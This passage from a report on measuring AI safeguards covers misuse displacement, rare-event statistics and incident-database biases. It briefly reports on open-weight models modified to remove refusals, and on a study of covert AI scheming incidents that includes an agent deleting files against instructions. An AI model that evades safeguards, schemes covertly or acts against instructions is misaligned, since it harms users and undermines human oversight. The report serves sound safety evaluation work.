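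Displacement and copying can also mask each other. Suppose 600 attempts move to B, and B responds by adding a weaker version of A's filter, which blocks 600 of the 1,600 attempts B now receives. B's count of unblocked attempts stays at 1,000, so B looks like an ideal control, unaffected by A's filter. A steady count at a competitor is therefore weak evidence that there were no spillovers.

### How much harm a moved attempt can do

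A count of attempts treats a request to a weak model like a request to a strong one. To get from attempts to harm, an analyst can weight each attempt by the harm expected from it, relative to an attempt on A's assistant before the filter. With weights w_B for B and w_O for open-weight models, A's filter changes monthly harm by

−1,000 + 600w_B + 150w_O.

If B's model is as useful to attackers as A's and open-weight models are half as useful, the change in harm is −325. If B's model is also half as useful, the change is −625. But if B's model is more useful than A's, with w_B at 1.6, harm rises by 35 despite 250 fewer attempts. A filter on the second-best model can therefore increase harm by sending people to the best one. A filter on the most capable model averts more harm than one would estimate from the number of attempts alone, because everyone who switches gets a weaker model.

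How much weight to give open-weight models depends on how far they trail the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general capability index.

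The lag appears to be longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks probably better indicate what an attacker would gain.

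The lag gives a rough idea of how long safeguards on closed models can hold back a new capability. Suppose a closed model becomes the first that can help with a certain attack, both A and B filter such requests from the start, and 800 attempts a month move to open-weight models as before. Those attempts do no harm until an open-weight model catches up. In the first year, the filters block 24,000 attempts, and 9,600 of them move. With a lag of seven months, 4,000 of the moved attempts reach a model that can help, so the filters avert the harm of 20,000 attempts. With a lag of three months, 7,200 reach such a model, so the filters avert the harm of 16,800. From the second year on, they avert the harm of 14,400 attempts a year with either lag. The calculation assumes that the same number of people turn to open-weight models before and after those models become useful for the attack. More would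 probably do so afterward, which would lower these figures.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company can tighten the filter on its own service at any time, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If an open-weight model can help with an attack, anyone who kept a copy can still use it for that purpose.

People have also made many modified versions that no longer refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 of these versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. Removing an original leaves its copies in place, often under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, so removals aimed at the largest distributors would reach more of them. One of those accounts, which had published 936 of the copies, has since disappeared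 from Hugging Face along with its models.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular real people, with just under 15 million downloads in total. A hosting site can stop new downloads by banning these variants, but people who already have the files can keep using them.

Neither set of figures measures misuse. 10a Labs counted pages on the site, and several pages can hold the same weights. It also found 1,643 applications built on models without refusals and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, but the number of applications does not show how many people use them or for what. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company can log their requests. In the example, an analyst is least likely to see the 150 attempts that moved to open-weight models. Counting only the attempts at A and B gives a fall of 400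 instead of 250 when only A filters, and a fall of 2,000 instead of 1,200 when B copies the filter.

### From one developer to the whole market

A regulator considering a rule for all developers needs to know what would happen if they all had the safeguard. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, show that comparing treated and untreated units measures substitution between the two groups. It does not measure the effect of treating everyone, which they call the scale effect and which depends on substitution out of the market.

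Suppose A and B each start with 1,000 attempts, and the safeguard is an identity check that deters some people who intend misuse. When A alone adds the check, it loses 400 attempts, of which 300 go to B and 100 leave both companies. Subtracting B's change from A's gives −400 − 300 = −700. When B adds the check too, it also loses 400 attempts, 300 of them to A. Each developer then has 900 attempts, only 100 fewer than at the start.

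Other patterns of movement would produce the same −700:

| Attempts A loses when it acts alone | Attempts B gains | A against B | Change at each developer when both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | −700 | −700 |
| 500 | 200 | −700 | −300 |
| 400 | 300 | −700 | −100 |
| 350 | 350 | −700 | 0 |

In the last row, the check only moves people back and forth, and requiring it everywhere would achieve nothing. An analyst who sees only the −700 cannot tell this row from the first. Truth on the Market illustrates the point with a concert, where a person who stands up sees better than the person behind, but nobody's view improves if the whole audience stands.

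Knowing the effect on A as well as the gap between A and B does not settle the matter either. In Minton and Mulligan's model,

effect on the treated = λ · (scale effect) + (1 − λ) · (treated-control difference),

where λ is the share of all spillovers that falls on the control group when everyone has the safeguard. In the identity-check example, A and B affect each other equally, so λ is one half, and the formula gives 0.5(−100) + 0.5(−700) = −400. In real data λ is unknown, though they expect it to be related to the share of the market that is treated.

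Researchers often prefer a small trial because it hardly disturbs the control group. If a minor developer adds a filter and its misusers scatter across several large competitors, no competitor's count changes much, so comparing the minor developer with them gives a good estimate of the filter's effect on that developer. But λ is close to zero in such a trial, so researchers can learn almost nothing about the effect of a general requirement, even from a perfect estimate. A larger trial doesn't necessarily help, because it also causes more spillover onto the remaining controls.

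Minton and Mulligan offer a solution for cases where something limits movement between parts of the market. If spillovers weaken with distance from the treated units, an analyst can estimate all three quantities by comparing groups at several distances. For AI, distance might mean how easily people can replace A's assistant, so an analyst could compare countries where B operates with countries where it does not. Open-weight models weaken this approach because people can download them almost anywhere.

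### Setting limits on unknown spillovers

An analyst who doesn't know where misuse goes may still know the direction of the spillover, and Mealli and Viviens show that this is enough for a one-sided bound. If A's filter can only have raised misuse at B, the comparison gives an upper limit on the fall the filter caused at A, which is 1,600 in the first example. If B copied the filter and misuse at B fell as a result, the comparison gives a lower limit. When displacement and copying happen together, the direction is unclear and the analyst can't rely on either bound.

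They also suggest dropping the comparison and looking at each group's change over time, assuming a limit on how much it would have changed without the policy. Suppose misuse at A, at B and on open-weight models would each have changed by no more than 100 attempts without A's filter. The effect at A is then between −1,100 and −900, the spillover onto B between +500 and +700, and the spillover onto open-weight models between +50 and +250. The total effect is therefore between −550 and +50, so the analyst cannot be sure that the filter reduced misuse. If the analyst can instead argue that total misuse would have changed by no more than 100 attempts, the range narrows to −350 to −150. Displacement between the groups cancels out in the total, but no group is left to serve as a control. The estimate then depends on a forecast of misuse without the filter, just as it does when a safeguard reaches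 everyone at once.

Wei (2026), in *Learning About Treatment Effects in Panels Under Unknown Interference*, studies what an analyst can learn from many control units when the policy might have affected any of them. The method assumes that, without the policy, every weighted average of the controls would have missed the treated unit's path by no more than a chosen multiple of that average's typical miss before the policy. The closer an average tracked the treated unit before the policy, the less error the method allows it. The true effect and spillovers must satisfy all these limits at once.

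One ambiguity remains however many controls there are, because adding the same number to the effect and to every spillover leaves every comparison unchanged. If the difference between A and B is −1,600, the effect on A and the spillover to B could be −1,600 and 0, −1,000 and +600, or −700 and +900. Only outside information can exclude some of these pairs. Wei allows for several kinds, such as the signs of the spillovers, a cap on their total size, or the fact that a count cannot be negative.

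In the example, suppose A's filter cannot have reduced misuse at B, and B cannot have gained more attempts than A lost. The effect at A then lies between −1,600 and −800, and the spillover onto B lies between 0 and +800. If a survey of blocked users also showed that at least half of the lost attempts went to B, the ranges would narrow to between −1,067 and −800 at A and between +533 and +800 at B. The survey would also narrow the range for the combined change at the two developers from between −1,600 and 0 to between −533 and 0. Modest evidence about where people go can be more useful than many additional control units.

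Wei's application to an Arizona law shows how wide the range of possible effects can be. The law required employers to verify that their workers could legally work in the United States. An earlier study had found that it reduced the targeted group's share of the state's population by 1.5 percentage points, but some of those people may have moved to the states that served as controls. Wei capped total spillovers at one, two or four times the size that Arizona's targeted group would have had without the law. Under every cap, the 95% range included both increases and decreases, so an effect of zero was possible, as was the original estimate.

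### A deepfake law and the closure of a large site

The closest thing to a real test of displacement comes from websites that share deepfake pornography. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. A week later MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down and said a critical service provider had cut it off.

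Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single event. They collected 48 weeks of activity, from November 2024 to September 2025, on three other forums: 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B. For each deepfake section, they combined the same site's sections for other kinds of pornography into a synthetic control, a weighted average that followed the same path as the deepfake section before the event. The estimated effect is the average gap between the deepfake section and its synthetic control over the 23 weeks after the vote.

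| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank among sections tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
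| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The p-values come from a placebo test. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis for each ordinary section as if the event had affected it, then ranked all sections by how much worse the synthetic control fitted after the event than before. On five of the seven measures, the section that the event actually affected ranks first, so the p-value is the lowest the test could produce. Only ten sections qualified for 4chan, so the lowest possible p-value there was 0.10, and no increase, however large, could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

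Timing weakens the case for two of the forums. On Website A, deepfake posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap was similar, at 762.7 posts, but the ratio of prediction error after the start date to error before it rose from 79 to 635, which suggests the break came in March. They note that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Users who lost MrDeepFakes in May could not have caused a rise in March unless they expected the closure.

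An incident took all of 4chan offline from April 14 to April 25, and the House voted three days after the site returned. The requests board was below its synthetic control before the outage and above it afterward. If people with unmet requests came back faster than other users, part of the gap is due to the outage.

Better or cheaper image generators would increase deepfake posts but have little effect on the sections for other pornography used as controls. The synthetic control would not reflect that growth, so the analysis would attribute it to the law and the closure. Spillovers could also distort the gap. If users who arrived from MrDeepFakes also posted in ordinary sections, they would raise the synthetic control and make the gap too small. The gap would be too large if existing users switched from ordinary sections to deepfakes.

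Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms. If so, MrDeepFakes must have lost at least part of what the other sites gained, but they did not measure activity on MrDeepFakes, which has closed. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site held 42,986 videos from 1,880 users by November 2023. That is an average of roughly 145 videos a week since the site was founded in 2018. The deepfake section of Website A and the AI-generated section of Website B together gained about 840 posts a week, almost six times as many.

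The number of people supports the same conclusion. Website A gained an extra 111 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks, which is more than all the users who had posted a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. The sites' content also differed. MrDeepFakes officially allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, though it enforced that rule loosely. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images, and most seemed to concern private individuals such as coworkers and classmates. MrDeepFakes was not an obvious place to make those requests, so its closure is unlikely to have caused most of them.

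These checks suggest that the increases came at least partly from growth in deepfake activity unrelated to displacement, but they don't rule displacement out. The data from Han and colleagues stop 18 months before the closure, and the site had been growing quickly. A post is not the same as a video, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count anyone who posts after two months without posting as newly active, so one person can count more than once. MrDeepFakes also had about 600,000 registered profiles, and some people who had only watched there may have started posting elsewhere. Some displacement is also plausible because MrDeepFakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

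On Website B, some of the shift between sections may only reflect a change in how users tagged their posts. If they began using "AI-generated" instead of "Celebrities", the fall of 64.8 in the "Celebrities" section could account for more than half of the rise of 102.7 in the "AI-generated" section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they cannot rule this out.

In terms of the earlier example, the study estimates the rise at B but not the fall at A. Total activity could have fallen even if every additional post came from a former MrDeepFakes user, because some users may have stopped posting. It could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the law. The results are still evidence against the idea that the law and the closure reduced deepfake activity on all the remaining forums.

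Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the three forums, so they mostly observed reactions to a law that nobody was yet applying there, and their findings also provide little evidence about enforcement. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that US authorities used the law in June 2026 to seize the domain names of two deepfake sites. To tell whether those sites' users stopped or moved elsewhere, an analyst would need counts from before the seizure, both from the two sites and from the places their users were likely to go.

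## Counting catastrophic harm that is rare and badly recorded

An analyst studying whether safeguards prevent AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties may have no attacks to count for years, whereas the study of deepfake forums had hundreds of posts a week. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. An analyst can learn very little about a safeguard from so few events, even with an ideal control group and no displacement.

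### How many events it takes to detect an effect

The Poisson distribution is the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the count over T years has an expected value of λT and a standard deviation of √(λT). When the expected count is 25, the standard deviation is 5, so the actual count will often be as low as 20 or as high as 30 by chance.

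Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of some kind of attack, and an analyst has equally long records from before and after it. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains how to simplify the comparison by treating the total number of events, n, as given. The number that fall in the first period then follows a binomial distribution, like heads in n tosses of a coin. Each event has a one-half chance of falling in the first period if the safeguard did nothing, and a two-thirds chance if it halved the rate. The analyst has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time.

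By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power of the test). The two coins differ by 1/6 in their expected share of heads. The standard deviation of that share is 0.5/√n for the fair coin and 0.471/√n for the other. To meet both conventions, the gap has to equal 1.96 standard deviations of the fair coin plus 0.84 of the biased one:

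1/6 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471) / √n.

This makes √n about 8.26 and n about 68. Two-thirds of those events fall before the safeguard, so the analyst needs about 46 expected events before and 23 after. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) includes a general formula for comparing two Poisson rates, based on a normal approximation, that gives nearly the same answer, 47 before and 23.5 after.

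If one event happens per decade on average, we would need 460 years of records before the safeguard to expect 46 events, and another 460 years of records after it. Apart from the safeguard's effect, the rate would also have to stay constant throughout, which is hard to believe of AI misuse over even two years.

Smaller effects take many more events to detect. In the earlier example, a filter that blocked 95% of requests reduced attacks from 10 a year to 8.1. Detecting that 19% reduction takes about 392 expected attacks before the filter and 318 after it, or about 39 years of data for each period. The filter would prevent nearly two attacks a year for decades before anyone could reliably detect its effect by counting attacks.

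A fall in attacks is harder to detect when attacks come in waves. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could cause many losses at once. Cundill and Alexander also give a formula for counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows. With an average of ten independent attacks a year, detecting a halving takes about five years of data on each side of the comparison. If waves of attacks raise the standard deviation of the yearly count from 3.2 to 7.7, it takes about 21 years on each side.

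### What quiet years are worth

An analyst who already knew how often attacks happen without the safeguard could test, without the earlier records, whether a period with no attacks is too long to be chance. If μ attacks are expected in a period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. If attacks would otherwise happen once a decade, the analyst would need about 30 years without one to reach that 5% level.

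*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the same arithmetic to drug trials. If none of n patients suffers a certain side effect, the upper 95% limit for its probability is 3/n. Likewise, if two years pass without an attack, the upper 95% limit is 1.5 attacks a year, fifteen times the rate of one attack a decade.

The rate of attacks without the safeguard is usually a guess, and if the guess is too high, any period without attacks will seem to show that the safeguard works. If the true rate is one attack a century, there is a 74% chance of 30 years without an attack even without the safeguard.

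A quiet spell that is too short for a significance test still contains some evidence, and Bayes' rule measures how much. The odds on a hypothesis change by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the rate without a safeguard is 0.1 attacks a year, and the analyst thinks it equally likely that the safeguard halves this rate or does nothing. Two quiet years have a probability of e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, if the safeguard works and e^(−0.2), or 81.9%, if it does not. The likelihood ratio is

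e^(−0.1) / e^(−0.2) = e^(0.1) ≈ 1.105,

which moves the analyst's belief that the safeguard works from 50% to about 52.5%. Reaching 95% would take 59 quiet years. So "nothing happened, so it worked" is a very weak argument after two years, although the evidence does point slightly in that direction.

Two years without an attack are also weak evidence for a critic who says the safeguard was not needed. One hypothesis is that there was never any threat, and the other is that there was a threat of 0.1 attacks a year, which the safeguard halved. Two years without an attack are certain under the first hypothesis and have a probability of 90.5% under the second. The likelihood ratio is again e^(0.1), so a 50% belief that there was no threat also rises to only 52.5%. If the safeguard stops every attack, two years without one are certain under both hypotheses and don't support the critic at all.

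An attack is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. A safeguard that halves the rate of attacks makes an attack half as likely at any given moment, so one attack offsets the evidence from about 14 quiet years. An analyst who initially gave the safeguard a 50% chance of working and then saw one attack in two years should still give it about a 36% chance.

The most severe harms may be rarer still. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Suppose models have gained them, and safeguards either undo the whole increase or do nothing. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is then 99.7% if the safeguards work and 98.5% if they don't. One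 such year would raise a person's confidence that the safeguards work from 50% to only 50.3%, and reaching 95% would take more than 240 such years.

People have drawn the wrong conclusions from much longer quiet periods than AI developers can point to. The Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle cited nearly forty years of peace as evidence that wars were becoming less frequent. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the century after he wrote was the most murderous in history. It also objects to the theory of a "Long Peace" since the Second World War, because major conflicts are so far apart that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful. Data on wars between states have few gaps from 1823 to 2003, but as *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out, researchers can still reach opposite conclusions about trends in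 conflict depending on which conflicts they include and how they define change.

### Heavy-tailed losses

A count of attacks or failures gives each one the same weight, however much damage it does. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, but a tally of software errors would count it the same as one that cost nothing. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) includes severity by defining expected loss as the chance that a system fails, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the expected severity of that harm.

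Some kinds of harm have heavy-tailed severity, which means that extreme events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would imply. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* describes how the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found this pattern in wars, whose frequency falls as an inverse power of the number of deaths. In general terms, the share of events with severity above x is

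P(S > x) = (x / x₀)^(−α),

where x₀ is the smallest severity that the formula covers and α sets how quickly large events become rare.

Suppose this formula describes attacks that do between $1 million and $100 billion in damage, and that α is 1. An attack ten times as large is then a tenth as common, so 90% of attacks do less than $10 million in damage and 99% do less than $100 million. But each tenfold range of damage contributes the same amount to the expected total, because the larger size of the attacks offsets their rarity. Three of the five ranges lie above $100 million, so the largest 1% of attacks account for 60% of the expected damage.

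A safeguard that stopped every attack below $100 million and none above it would avert 99% of attacks but only 40% of the damage. A safeguard that stopped only the largest 1% would avert the other 60% of the damage while barely reducing the number of attacks. With ten attacks a year, about nine years in ten would pass without an attack above $100 million. In most years, an analyst who multiplied the number of attacks by their average recorded damage would underestimate the risk.

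If α is below 1, the largest events contribute even more, and the expected severity is infinite unless something caps the size of an event. *Forecasting* cites estimates of α below 1 for war deaths. Nobody has a comparable estimate for catastrophic misuse of AI, and the past may not predict it well. Trout and colleagues say the most severe AI incidents seem to be getting worse. They contrast a refund policy that a chatbot made up in 2022 with the wrongful-death cases of 2025.

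### The six filters before an incident enters a database

All these calculations assume a complete record. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is better evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did. If records capture only half of all attacks, two years without a recorded attack in the earlier example raise a 50% belief to 51.2% instead of 52.5%. A catastrophe is hard to overlook, but investigators might not discover that the attackers used AI.

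To study ordinary incidents, most researchers rely on public databases that draw mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter such a database. The table uses invented pass rates to show how many of 1,000 incidents would remain after each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that pass | Incidents left |
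|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can detect the harm | 80% | 800 |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes it as an AI failure | 50% | 400 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 90% | 360 |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 40% | 144 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 70% | 101 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | 90% | 91 |

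No single filter removes more than 60% of the incidents that reach it, but together they remove 91%. Because the pass rates multiply, raising each by a tenth of its value would increase the number of incidents in the database by 77%, from 91 to 161, with no change in harm. If publicity about AI raised only the attribution rate, from 50% to 75%, the count would rise to 136.

Some types of incident are also more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user if it spreads on social media. They think it would probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Terrorism-related incidents fall in between, because governments may suppress them for national security reasons.

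Misuse is especially hard to track because attackers do not disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams but found the evidence too weak for both. Missing reports of failed attacks make it much harder to estimate what safeguards prevent, because when a safeguard stops an attack, the public record looks the same as if nobody had tried.

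### When a safeguard changes what people detect

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If a database captures 9% of incidents in both years, its count halves when harm halves. But safeguards such as account monitoring can change the share of incidents detected, so the bias may not be stable between the periods before and after a safeguard is introduced.

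Suppose 100 harmful incidents happen in a year and the developer detects 40% of them. It then introduces monitoring that halves the number of incidents and doubles the detection rate. Reports stay exactly the same:

100 × 0.4 = 50 × 0.8 = 40.

If monitoring halves harm but doubles the share of incidents detected, the number of reports stays the same, and an analyst who looks only at reports would conclude that monitoring had no effect. If detection instead tripled from 20% to 60% while harm fell from 100 incidents to 50, reports would rise from 20 to 30. A filter might also drive people to open-weight models, where no company can see what they do. If that cut the detection rate from 40% to 20%, reports would fall by half even if harm stayed the same.

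Even rough knowledge of the detection rate can help a lot. Suppose the analyst knows only that the developer detected between 30% and 50% of incidents before monitoring and between 60% and 90% afterward. The 40 reports in each period then imply between 80 and 133 incidents before and between 44 and 67 after. The reduction is therefore between 13 and 89 incidents. This range is wide, but it excludes zero, so monitoring must have had some effect if harm would otherwise have stayed constant. A developer could estimate detection rates by planting test cases and counting how many its monitoring finds, although real offenders may be harder to catch.

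OpenAI's figures show how much estimates of violations depend on the detection rate. Trout and colleagues calculate that the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI detected the same share of violations in both years, violations per message also fell by 12%, but they fell by 56% if that share doubled and rose by about 75% if it halved. Trout and colleagues think that greater investment in detection may have hidden an improvement, but the two growth rates alone can't confirm this.

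### Biases in incident data

To find out whether incidents were growing more slowly than the use of AI, Trout and colleagues combined four incident series, from lawsuits, the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures, and compared them with an index of usage. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

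These series are biased in different directions. The AI Incident Database depends on media coverage and voluntary submissions, so public interest in AI can raise its count. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering incidents that would once have made news, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting outweighs the effect of public interest. The companies disclose more when they invest more in detection, and their disclosures mix harm that may have happened with harm they prevented. Several of the notices to OpenAI may be about the same incident. The number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as on harm, and the series mostly covers the United States.

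A single decision can also account for most of the actions counted in a year. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the existing links. Those removals would have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, so Trout and colleagues left them out.

The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two series. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the series share. If the share of incidents that get recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen just as much without any improvement in safety.

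Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of these themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Missing dates also complicate before-and-after comparisons. Of the 1,901 incidents, 865 had no date for when the harm began and were assigned the date under which the database listed them. Databases can take months to add a report, so an incident from before a safeguard could be counted in the period after it. This would make the safeguard look less effective than it was.

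The choice of what to count can matter more than any of these biases. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users. They searched the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, and made their own estimate from companies' figures and surveys.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
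| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10-fold |
| Instances of harm in individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

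Two broad reports account for nearly all of the 5,000-fold increase. The database listed one of them, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, as a single incident. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so later coverage of the same case can become a new entry. Removing such duplicates and general stories reduced the 77 entries for 2025 to three individual cases, with four instances of harm in total.

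The last two rows imply that the share of these conversations in which a chatbot responded harmfully fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues interpret a pattern like this as a sign that existing safeguards are working. But the estimate assumes that all major chatbots respond as OpenAI's did in the company's own tests on difficult conversations. Because the fall is based on a developer's own test results, it isn't independent evidence that the safeguards work.

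### When a surrogate outcome can stand in for catastrophe

If catastrophes are too rare to count, an analyst can count a more frequent surrogate outcome, such as harmful answers. This nearly solves the problem of precision. With 1,000 harmful answers a month, an analyst could detect a halving with less than two days of data from before a safeguard is introduced and less than two days from after. But it is hard to show that fewer harmful answers mean fewer catastrophes.

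Let N be the number of surrogate events and q the expected number of catastrophes per surrogate event, so that expected catastrophes equal Nq. A safeguard that changes N₀ to N₁ and q₀ to q₁ changes the risk by a factor of

(N₁ / N₀) × (q₁ / q₀).

The surrogate gives the right answer only if q stays the same. Even if the surrogate and the catastrophe rose and fell together in the past, the safeguard may break the connection between them.

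In the earlier filter example, answered requests fell by 95%, from 1,000 to 50, but attacks fell by only 19%, from 10 to 8.1. Attacks per answered request rose from 0.01 to 0.16 because most capable people had another source. Completed tasks would have been a much better surrogate than answered requests. They also fell by 19%, from 100 to 81, because one in ten people who completed the task went on to attack, with or without the filter. Surrogates close to the final harm leave fewer steps at which their relationship to it can change, but they are usually harder to observe.

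Safety benchmarks, which score a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, are a common surrogate and can mislead in a similar way. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or problems with how organizations deployed a system, rather than defects in the model. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot persona. Such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold, so a model's score on a benchmark that rates replies one at a time could improve without making similar deaths less likely.

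The study has limits as evidence against benchmarks. Two coders agreed only moderately on which kind of failure caused an incident, and Jiao and colleagues treat those findings as provisional. The incidents also leave out any harm that benchmarks prevented. If developers use benchmarks to find and fix dangerous models before release, the remaining incidents would come mostly from deployment and misuse, even if benchmarks had prevented a great deal of harm.

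Analysts might be able to use small incidents to study large ones if the same process produces both. If attacks follow the inverse power law that Richardson found for wars, and a safeguard halves the number of attacks of every size, an analyst could estimate its effect on catastrophic attacks from the many small ones. But a safeguard may stop amateurs more easily than experts. It would then prevent small attacks and leave the large ones, and the analyst would overestimate how much it reduces catastrophic risk.

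*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for small incidents that might precede a loss of control over AI. It searched more than 183,000 chatbot and agent transcripts shared on the social network X. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it found 698 incidents related to scheming, which means the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users do not intend, and none was catastrophic. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold, so greater public attention probably does not explain the whole increase. The increase could still reflect heavier use of AI as well as riskier systems. An agent that deletes files against instructions might have the same flaw as one that could damage critical infrastructure, but there have been no catastrophes from which to estimate q.

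Without such data, analysts have to rely on judgment to connect a surrogate to catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a randomized trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If the improvement itself caused that doubling, a safeguard that removed it would halve the risk, rather than cutting it by 80% as the fivefold figure might suggest. The true reduction could be smaller, because a fivefold result would also show that AI had become more capable in general, and forecasters may have expected that to raise the risk in ways the safeguard would not affect.

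## Allowing for adversaries who adapt

When a new filter is introduced, some people who want to misuse AI look for a way around it, some switch to another kind of attack, and some give up. The filter's effect depends on how many people do each, and those numbers change as people learn, so an estimate from last quarter may no longer be accurate.

Let H(s, r) be the harm that occurs when s is 1 with the safeguard and 0 without it, and r is the way attackers behave. Attackers behave in way r₀ if there is no safeguard and in way r₁ once they have responded to one. The full effect is then

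H(1, r₁) − H(0, r₀) = [H(1, r₀) − H(0, r₀)] + [H(1, r₁) − H(1, r₀)].

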